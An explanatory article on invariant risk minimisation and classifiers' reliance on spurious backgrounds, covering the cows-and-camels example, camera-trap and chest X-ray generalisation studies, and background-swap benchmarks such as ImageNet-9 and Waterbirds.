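# Invariant Risk Minimisation and the Cows-versus-Camels Problem

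## The cows-and-camels example and the terms it needs

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data gathered under several conditions, with the aim that the models will also work under new ones. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address a common failure of ordinary training. A model can do well on its training data by relying on a correlation that happens to hold there, then make mistakes where that correlation doesn't hold. IRM looks for patterns whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across all the training conditions, and discards the rest.

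The cows-and-camels example is set in supervised learning. People collect examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cow" or "camel". An algorithm then searches for a function that reproduces the labels from the inputs. When the labels are categories, the function is called a classifier. Classifiers for photographs have often been convolutional neural networks, which are large adjustable functions that build up their answers from patterns in small patches of pixels.

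### A thought experiment and its source

Arjovsky and colleagues open their paper with a story about a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs of cows and camels. Because of a selection bias, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. The researchers in the story work out that it has used "a simple cheat", classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

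*Invariant Risk Minimization* calls this a thought experiment and reports no such photographs or network. Its experiments use simulated variables and coloured handwritten digits. For the story, it cites Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a paper about recognising wild animals in places that a model has not seen before. The first figure in that 2018 paper shows three photographs of cows with the output of a commercial image tagger, ClarifAI. The tagger attaches many labels to each picture, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the figure gives the top five.

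| Photograph | Confidence in "cow" | Confidence in "mammal" | Other labels in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | 0.99 | 0.98 | grass, pasture, no person |
| Cow on a beach | not in the top five | not in the top five | beach, seashore, water, outdoors, no person |
| Another cow by the water | not in the top five | 0.96 | beach, water, two, no person |

The tagger labels the cow in the pasture with near certainty. Its list for the beach photograph includes neither "cow" nor "mammal", and its list for the third includes "mammal" but not "cow". These results are suggestive, but three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and Beery and colleagues themselves use the word "anecdotally". "Cow" may have come sixth on the beach, and nobody held the size or pose of the animals constant while changing the scenery. The tagger also never had to choose between cows and camels, and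 "camel" appears in none of the three lists. The figure therefore supports the claim that a cow in an unfamiliar place can be hard to recognise, but not the claim that a classifier will mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

Beery and colleagues did not train a model to tell cows from camels, though later papers often describe the story as their experiment. Their models sorted animals into 15 classes in pictures from automatic cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest, and made many more errors at new places. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, write that Beery and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell camels from cows, and that it failed on cows on beaches. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues give the same account in the opening paragraph of *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*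 (2021), and a footnote in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) also credits Beery and colleagues with a cow-and-camel model. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, come closer to the true history by citing the failure to Beery and colleagues "via" Arjovsky and colleagues.

The example is an excellent illustration, but it provides no evidence of how often networks fail in this way, or how badly. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) later turned it into a synthetic test problem, with columns of numbers standing in for animal and background.

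### What ordinary training minimises

Ordinary training follows the principle of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, credit to Vapnik's work of 1991. It starts from a loss function ℓ, which scores each prediction. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody has the whole distribution, so ERM minimises the average loss on the n training examples instead:

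$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

With the simple loss, this average is the share of training pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The formula has no term for how the classifier reaches its answer, so a classifier that relies on the grass scores the same as one that relies on the animal's outline if both make the same number of mistakes.

Low training error is evidence of low future error only if there are enough training examples for the model's flexibility. The training and test examples must also be independent draws from the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom recalls hearing Professor Ghahramani call this second assumption "the big lie in machine learning". Test data that come from a different distribution than the training data are called out of distribution. A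 picture of a cow on a beach is an example, since such pictures were rare or absent in the data the imaginary researchers collected.

Common practice makes the assumption look truer than it is. Researchers usually shuffle all their examples before dividing them into a training set and a test set. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the compilers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from NIST, shuffled them so that both sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the training and test distributions similar, but as Arjovsky and colleagues put it, shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". It also discards the record of which examples came from which source.

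### Environments, features and the worst case

IRM needs that record. An environment is a set of examples collected under one condition, such as one country, one hospital or one camera. All environments have the same variables, such as photographs and animal names, but the joint distribution of those variables may differ. Here $R^e(f)$ is the risk of classifier $f$ in environment $e$, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of environments in the training data, and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is the larger set in which the classifier must work, most of which nobody has sampled.

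A feature is anything that one can compute from the input, such as the amount of green in the picture or the outline of the animal. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, and spurious if that relation changes from one environment to another. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines this relation using probability, calling a feature stable if the probability of each label, given the feature, does not depend on the environment, and unstable otherwise. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues require only that the expected label, given the feature, stay the same, which is equivalent for a yes-or-no label coded as 1 and 0. Both definitions allow the feature itself to become rarer or more common.

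A feature can be invariant but useless. For example, a classifier that ignores the picture and always gives the same answer uses nothing that could vary, but it cannot distinguish cows from camels. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues therefore also require an invariant feature to carry some information about the label.

Finally there is the quantity that the whole effort tries to make small. Arjovsky and colleagues define the out-of-distribution risk of a classifier as its highest risk in any environment that it must serve:

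$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

This is a severe standard. A classifier with 1% error in ninety-nine environments and 90% error in the hundredth has an out-of-distribution risk of 90%, however rare the hundredth is. ERM minimises average error over the training data, so a failure in a rare environment raises that average only slightly, and a failure in an environment missing from the data doesn't affect it.

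### Two countries, 80% and 90%

Arjovsky and colleagues give their story some numbers. In one environment 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture; in another, because the pictures come from a different country, the figure is 90%. Suppose that the same holds for camels and sand, and that each country supplies 500 pictures of each animal. Add a third country, absent from the training data, where background and animal agree in only 10% of pictures. (The authors use the same three percentages for their experiment with coloured digits.)

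| | Country A | Country B | A and B pooled | Country C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on green | 400 | 450 | 850 | 50 |
| Cows on sand | 100 | 50 | 150 | 450 |
| Camels on sand | 400 | 450 | 850 | 50 |
| Camels on green | 100 | 50 | 150 | 450 |
| "Green means cow" is right | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| A shape rule is right (assumed) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last row is an assumption added for comparison. It describes a rule that looks only at the animal's outline. Some outlines are blurred or half hidden, so the rule gets three out of four pictures right everywhere.

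On the pooled pictures, "green means cow" is right in 1,700 cases out of 2,000, or 85%, and the shape rule is right in 1,500. ERM therefore selects the background rule. If the two clues err independently, a classifier that can use both still makes the fewest mistakes on the pooled data by always following the background, because the background is more likely to be right when the clues disagree. In country C, that rule is right in 100 pictures out of 1,000. If the classifier must work in all three countries, the out-of-distribution risk is 90% for the background rule and 25% for the shape rule.

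The result depends on shape being only 75% accurate. If shape identified the animal perfectly, a shape rule would also be more accurate than a grass rule on the pooled data, and the table would not explain why a network would rely on the grass.

The difference between 80% and 90% agreement is the only sign in the training data of what happens in country C. With a thousand pictures from each country, the difference is about six standard errors, too large to be an accident of sampling. The relationship between background and animal changed between A and B, while the relationship between outline and animal stayed the same. Pooling the pictures and dropping the country names leaves only an overall agreement rate of 85%, which could also have come from two countries at 85% each, or from one at 70% and one at 100%. Testing on a random sample of the shuffled pictures does not reveal the problem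 either, because the sample also has about 85% agreement and the background rule scores as well on it as it did in training.

Randomly splitting the shuffled data in two does not restore the clue, because both halves follow the same distribution. The environments have to reflect real differences in how the data arose, and someone has to have recorded those differences.

### Spurious relative to what?

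The pasture is a spurious feature, but it is still real evidence of a cow. In countries A and B, a green background raises the probability of a cow from 50% to 80% or 90%, so anyone who sees a blurred brown shape in a meadow has good reason to guess "cow". Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues similarly note that people who label images may rely on the background when the object is blurred.

How long the evidence stays reliable depends on its source. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise because a dataset is a distorted sample of it. The correlation between cows and pasture is probably a mix of both, since cows graze on grass and photographers have habits about which cows they photograph and where. The rule "green means cow" keeps working as long as the grazing and the habits stay the same.

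In the table, a developer who will serve only countries A and B faces a highest error of 20% with the background rule and 25% with the shape rule, and so should choose the background rule. The same is true for any collection of countries in which agreement stays above 75%. Adding country C reverses the choice, even though the training pictures are the same. The background is still informative in C, where a rule that labels green backgrounds "camel" would be right 90% of the time. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* builds on this observation. A model that discards unstable features loses accuracy it could have had if there were a way to learn how those features relate to the label in the new country.

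Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for a correlation between two variables when neither causes the other. Bell and Wang give an example where the two usages conflict. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so tide and moonlight are correlated though neither causes the other. A statistician calls that correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to use for prediction. The correlation is also invariant, by the definition used for IRM, across any environments in which the moon behaves as usual.

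Bell and Wang also looked at what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious" in practice. Of the 287 papers they coded, 44% treat a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise to unseen data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, and only 4% use a causal definition (a paper could count under several headings). Researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely say to which distributions a model should generalise. This is a serious gap, because no correlation holds under every possible change. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues argue that for any two-class classifier, one can imagine an environment in which every label is the opposite of what the classifier predicts, so its error there is 100%. If $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ may contain any environment, every classifier has the worst possible out-of-distribution risk, and every feature is spurious.

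Someone therefore has to decide which environments belong in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Arjovsky and colleagues include hypothetical environments as well as observed ones, even environments with the Sun switched off, and exclude mainly those that change how the label, on average, depends on its own causes. The pasture is bound to count as spurious across such a wide set. A farmer who wants a camera to count cows in one green field may reasonably choose a much narrower set.

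## Photographs and camera traps: recognition in unfamiliar places

Unlike that farmer, most people who put out wildlife cameras need a model trained on pictures from a few places to work wherever the next camera goes. Their cameras, called camera traps, stay in one spot and take pictures whenever heat or motion triggers them. The scenery behind the animals therefore hardly changes at any one camera, and no photographer chooses what to frame. Each camera is an environment, and moving a model to a new one tests whether it can recognise animals against unfamiliar scenery.

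### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Researchers had already reported high accuracy on camera-trap pictures, including 94.9% on a large collection from the Serengeti. Beery and colleagues noted that none of this work reported results for cameras absent from the training data, so they built a dataset to test this. Each of its 57,868 images is labelled with an animal class or as empty. They used images from a single region so that the same species would appear at both the training cameras and the new ones.

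The researchers trained on pictures from ten of the cameras, held back nine for testing, and used the twentieth to decide when to stop training. At the ten training cameras, pictures from even days went into training and pictures from odd days into a separate test set. Splitting at a single date would have introduced seasonal differences in vegetation and animals between the two sets. The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One version received whole images, and another received only the area inside the rectangle that human annotators had drawn around the animal. The error rates below exclude empty frames.

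| Input | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras | Gap in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Cropped animals, best picture of each burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 118% |

The cameras take up to five pictures each time something triggers them. The last row uses a lenient measure, in which a burst counts as correct if the classifier got any one picture right. Even so, errors more than doubled at new cameras.

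A classifier could use the background here much as it could with the cows. The rocks in a picture identify the camera, and each camera records its own mix of species, so the background narrows down the likely animals. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera-trap models for British wildlife, attributes the loss of accuracy at new places largely to this repeated background.

The cropping results give that explanation only weak support. Cropping removes most of the background and nearly halves the gap, from 22.0 points to 11.4. But it also makes the animal fill the frame, which helps at known and new cameras alike. If the background had been the main reason for the extra errors at new cameras, cropping should have eliminated a larger share of the errors there. It eliminated 52% of them, compared with 57% at known cameras. Cropping also leaves a little background around the animal,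 and it doesn't undo the differences between locations in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera (some use infrared, others a white flash). Two of the failures on cropped pictures that Beery and colleagues show have no obvious link to scenery. The classifier took one bobcat for a domestic cat and another, in an unfamiliar pose, for a raccoon.

More pictures from the same cameras would not have closed the gap in accuracy between known and new cameras. On cropped animals, using all the available pictures per camera instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new cameras only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimate that a classifier needs about 10,000 training pictures of an animal to do as well at new cameras as it does at known ones with 500, though they based this estimate on lines fitted through widely scattered points. Increasing the number of training cameras from two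 to ten made little difference, although they expected many more cameras to narrow the gap. They also tried training the network so that its features would not reveal which camera took the picture, but saw no improvement.

Detecting animals transferred to new cameras much better than identifying their species. A detector's score (mean average precision, where 100 is perfect) fell from about 77 to 71 at new cameras, and by less than one point when the detector could use the most confident picture of each burst. Current practice also separates the two tasks. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders*, the standard first stage is now MegaDetector, which finds animals of any species and discards empty frames. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that classifying a detector's crops instead of whole images improves species accuracy.

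### Newer models and another continent

Those error rates describe a 2018 network. Camera traps have since become a standard test of how models handle a change of distribution. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of such tests, includes the camera-trap dataset iWildCam and reports drastic differences between cameras in illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how common each animal is. These differences make iWildCam realistic but poorly suited to isolating the effect of the background. Researchers still use it to study changes of location, as in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which uses separate cameras for training, validation and testing. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) instead studies change over time by following recognition throughout a deployment.

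In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) repeated the Caltech comparison with models based on CLIP, an OpenAI vision-language model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a bobcat", without any training on the specific task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The best model was WildCLIP, a version of CLIP for wildlife. After training on the Caltech cameras, it misclassified 8.3% of the animals at known cameras and 15.5% at new ones, a gap of 7.2 points. The 2018 network had about the same error on crops at known cameras, but its gap was 11.4 points. The comparison is rough because Santamaria and colleagues used MegaDetector to select the pictures, so the test sets differ slightly.

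Unfamiliarity may not explain all of the remaining gap. The original CLIP model, which had no training on either group of Caltech cameras, correctly classified 39.1% of the test pictures from the "known" cameras and 34.7% of those from the "new" ones. Pictures from the nine held-out cameras seem to be inherently somewhat harder to classify, which can easily happen when only nine cameras are drawn at random.

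Santamaria and colleagues also trained models on pictures from the Serengeti and tested them in America. CLIP with an adapter, a small trainable add-on, was right on 84.77% of Serengeti test pictures but only 16.17% of those from the nine American cameras. The species changed along with the place, however. The Serengeti data have 46 classes and the American data 16, and the two lists differ. A fairer comparison is with the original CLIP, which was right on 34.67% of the same American pictures, so training on the Serengeti more than halved the model's accuracy in America.

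Their own model, WildIng, uses text to reduce this loss. A language model writes descriptions of each species, a vision-language model describes the animal in the picture, and the classifier compares the descriptions as well as the images. The researchers hope that an animal's description stays the same wherever it is photographed. (The name stands for "wildlife image invariant representation model", but the method does not use IRM.) WildIng reached 39.96% accuracy at the nine American cameras, only slightly above the 37.55% of the pretrained model it builds on.

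### Polar bears on grass

Moving to a new camera location changes many things about a scene at once. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of backgrounds more directly in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They built a dataset, CounterAnimal, from unedited animal photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled the background of each remaining one, such as snow, grass or water. They then ran one CLIP model on all the pictures. For each animal on which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put the photographs from the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and those from the background with the lowest in a "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears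 on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

Wang and colleagues sorted the backgrounds into two groups by the model's accuracy and did not count how often each background occurs. People usually describe the groups as common and uncommon backgrounds, which is mostly right.

The table gives accuracy for some of the tested models, each of which chose among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. ViT-B/32 is a smaller image network than ViT-L/14.

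| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to sort the photographs) | LAION400M, images and captions from the web | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's images and captions | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's images and captions | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B, strictly filtered | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
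| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Every model did worse on the hard group. The drops were smaller for larger CLIP models and for those trained on cleaner data, while more data alone did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to these backgrounds, but their method favours that result because they chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, and other CLIP models probably share its weaknesses. A test built around an ImageNet model's failures could well give the opposite ranking. With a different set of misleading pictures, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The drops for ImageNet models are in one way more convincing than those for CLIP models,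 since no ImageNet model was used to select the photographs.

Wang and colleagues also tested two chatbots that can take images as input, giving them 20 names to choose from instead of 1,000. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 47.99% to 39.73%, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.06% to 30.09%, a loss of a quarter of its correct answers. Both models date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to the multimodal models of 2026.

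The hard photographs may also be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey. If the backgrounds caused the whole drop, accuracy on the two groups should then be about equal. For a large CLIP model, the gap only fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so the two groups must also differ in other ways, perhaps in pose or lighting. The 6.5-point reduction is only a rough estimate of the background's effect, because the procedure also enlarges the animal and uses the correct label to choose which cut-out to keep.

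*SwordBench* (2026), which reuses CounterAnimal, takes the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. That interpretation is fair as long as it doesn't imply that CLIP relies only on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs for a harder test, in which each animal appears against only one background during training.

The same ambiguity arises when many models are compared. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted natural images by how strongly they contain common spurious cues, and compared the accuracy of 89 models on images with and without those cues. The accuracy gaps tended to be large for the same classes across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. This may be because the models all relied on the same cues, or because images without the cues are harder for any model.

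### Hospitals in chest X-rays

In medicine, the hospital can play the role of the camera. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. According to the labels, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

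A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure was misleading because most of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai, so a rule that ranks patients only by hospital has an AUC of 0.861 on the same test. That rule cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Tested on each hospital separately, the network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

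In Indiana the joint network did at least as well as networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725). Its score therefore fell from 0.931 more because that earlier score was inflated than because the network did badly in Indiana. The Indiana figures are also uncertain, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The X-rays contain enough information to identify the hospital. A separate network trained to do this was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the tokens, because the heatmaps came from a different network. The pneumonia network could have identified the hospital without them, since on average 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least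 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a clue by assembling training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but different splits of the cases between the two hospitals. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital a better clue improved performance at the training hospitals but not in Indiana, which is strong evidence that the networks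 used the clue. The experiment does not identify which marks in the image revealed the hospital.

### Different features, same errors

The camera-trap comparisons include no such intervention. Two classifiers trained on the Caltech pictures could fail at a new camera for different reasons. One might recognise a bobcat by the rocks behind it, and the other by its ears and tail, but only as they look in infrared pictures taken from above. At a new camera with a white flash and a low angle, both would fail, possibly with identical error rates. A method like IRM might stop the first classifier from relying on the rocks, but the second would need to learn from bobcats in more kinds of light and from more angles.

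Researchers cannot tell these two classifiers apart by counting errors on unaltered photographs, because the scenery, light, angle and animal all change together. To learn which feature a model used, they have to change only the background.

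## Experiments that change only the background

The usual method is to cut the animal out of its photograph and paste it onto another scene. If a classifier recognises a bobcat against the original rocks but not against a lake, the change of scene caused the error, because the bobcat's pixels are the same in both pictures. Researchers do this with thousands of pictures and compare accuracy on two sets that show the same objects on different backgrounds.

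Pasting an animal onto a new background leaves rough edges and lighting that doesn't match the scene, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may fail simply because the picture looks odd. A fair experiment therefore compares pasted pictures with other pasted pictures. Researchers also choose which animals to pair with which backgrounds, so they can show that the background changes the classifier's answer, and by how much for those pairings, but not how often a combination like a bobcat in front of a lake will appear in ordinary photographs.

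### Nine classes, cut and recombined

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of such pictures called ImageNet-9. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures in each. A standard algorithm traced the outline of each object, and the researchers removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then made two versions of each picture, one with a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. Both versions contain the same cut-out with the same rough edges, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of a background that fits the class.

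The table shows results for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. One copy was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
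| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The gap in accuracy between the two pasted versions is 6.0 points for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 14.3 for the one trained on the nine classes. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Measured against the unaltered pictures, the loss would have been about 20 points for both copies of ResNet-50. The ImageNet copy loses 14 of those points even when the new background fits the class, so that part of the loss probably has more to do with the pasting than with what the background shows.

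It is unclear why training on ImageNet makes networks less dependent on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues suspected that its finer classes or larger size was the reason. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information. Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy comes from the object, because the size of the patched area is a clue to what was removed. A network trained only on objects against plain black still scored 23% on the background-only pictures.

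The study's most quoted result is that, for 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, since they tried many backgrounds for each object. With a random background, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes was wrong on 24.4% of pictures. Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others, and the most effective insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

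Xiao and colleagues also report that a classifier gets about 35% of the pictures right in their original form but wrong once the object is placed on a random background. That figure overstates how much the classifier depends on backgrounds, since it includes errors caused by the pasting.

More accurate classifiers were generally less easily misled. Among the five ImageNet networks in the main comparison, the least accurate on ImageNet (67.9%) had a gap of 13.6 points and the most accurate (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8, though ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell between theirs, had the smallest gap. The most accurate network was also better than the least accurate at classifying backgrounds alone (20.6% against 15.7%). These results are compatible because a network can extract more from the background and still make fewer mistakes when background and object conflict, if its recognition of objects has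 improved more.

The training data also affects how much a network depends on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on these pictures rose by 17.3 points, and its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 15%, close to guessing. It did somewhat worse on unaltered photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

### Waterbirds

ImageNet-9 measures a correlation already present in people's photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead set the strength of the correlation themselves. They took birds from CUB, a collection of 200 species, and pasted each one onto a new scene. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes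 are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, half of each group appears on water and half on land.

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The counts below come from *SwordBench*.

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
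| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 by ERM in three ways: until it fitted the training data, with a strong penalty on large weights, and for a single pass through the data.

| ERM training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy in testing |
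|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fits the data | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Guessing between two classes would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 6.7% means that the network almost always gave the wrong answer in that group. In either group where bird and background disagree, the wrong answer is the one that matches the background. The worst group is probably waterbirds on land. If so, the background isn't the only influence, because landbirds are over three times as common as waterbirds in training, which also favours the answer "landbird". Longer training raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%, but the network then classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which suggests that it had partly memorised them.

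The average accuracy of 97.3% barely reflects the failure because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a point. Whether a user should care more about the average or the 60.0% accuracy on this group depends on how often waterbirds appear in forests. The Waterbirds dataset can't be used to estimate that frequency, because its designers chose to put 95% of waterbirds on water backgrounds.

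The ERM figure also varies with the training procedure. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for the same type of network, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports 70.8%. Roder and Schweighofer stopped training when accuracy peaked on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, like those in the test set. This favours networks that rely less on the background, but a developer with only skewed data could not do the same.

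Roder and Schweighofer then removed the 240 training pictures in which bird and background disagree. These are only 5% of the training set, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and unweighted accuracy on the whole test set fell from 93.6% to 68.4%. When bird and background agree in every training picture, the labels are equally consistent with classifying by either one.

In the same study, cutting out the birds and swapping their backgrounds during training raised worst-group accuracy to about 92%, even without the 240 pictures. This is strong evidence that the correlation in the training data caused the failures, because breaking it would have helped less if waterbirds on land were simply hard to see.

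### Pasted edges and misnamed birds

Every bird in Waterbirds is a cut-out, so rough edges alone cannot explain why models do so much worse on one group than another. The artificiality matters more when testing a model trained only on ordinary photographs. It also limits what the dataset represents, since photographers would rarely find a tern in front of a bamboo forest, and four types of scene are a small sample of the places where birds live.

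Some labels are also wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that similar species names led to some land birds being labelled as waterbirds, and it provides a corrected version. A list of species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) suggests how this could happen. It marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although all three live on land. Each name contains "tern", and terns are on Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds, so a text search for "tern" would match all three.

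If those are the mislabelled species in Waterbirds, the error is large enough to matter. CUB has about 59 pictures per species, so three species would account for roughly 7% of all the pictures labelled "waterbird". A network trained on Waterbirds can learn the wrong labels, because they appear in both the training and test data. A model that already classifies meadowlarks correctly as landbirds would have those answers scored as errors.

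The original collection also has errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of telling similar categories apart, reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. Most of these errors probably do little harm here, since a gull labelled as the wrong species of gull is still labelled a waterbird.

### Scenes filled in by generative models

Newer experiments use generative models to remove the original object and fill the hole, so no black rectangles are left in the backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) made 1,137 empty scenes from ImageNet photographs this way and checked each by eye. They pasted in objects from 918 classes to test how accuracy changes as object and scene become less alike.

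This requires a measure of distance between classes. The last layer of a classifier stores a vector $u_i$ for each class $i$, and related classes tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

which Bersch and colleagues put on a common scale and averaged over ten classifiers. For each scene, they ranked the classes by their distance from the object that had originally been there. A scene that once held a hen might then receive another bird at the near end of the scale, and a television at the far end.

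Accuracy fell as the distance between object and scene grew for all 35 models, including CLIP, with a drop of 9 to 19 points from the nearest to the farthest pairings. Pasting alone doesn't explain the trend, because all these pictures are composites. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position, for the particular object and scene, and, in a separate sample of 30,000 composites, for how sharply the edges stood out. They could not fully separate the meaning of a scene from its visual fit with the object, such as matching light or perspective.

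In a minority of scenes, more often human settings than natural ones, objects went against the average and became easier to recognise as the distance grew. Measuring distance with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words also changed the shape of the curves. Nobody has checked whether people would rank the pairings as the classifiers do.

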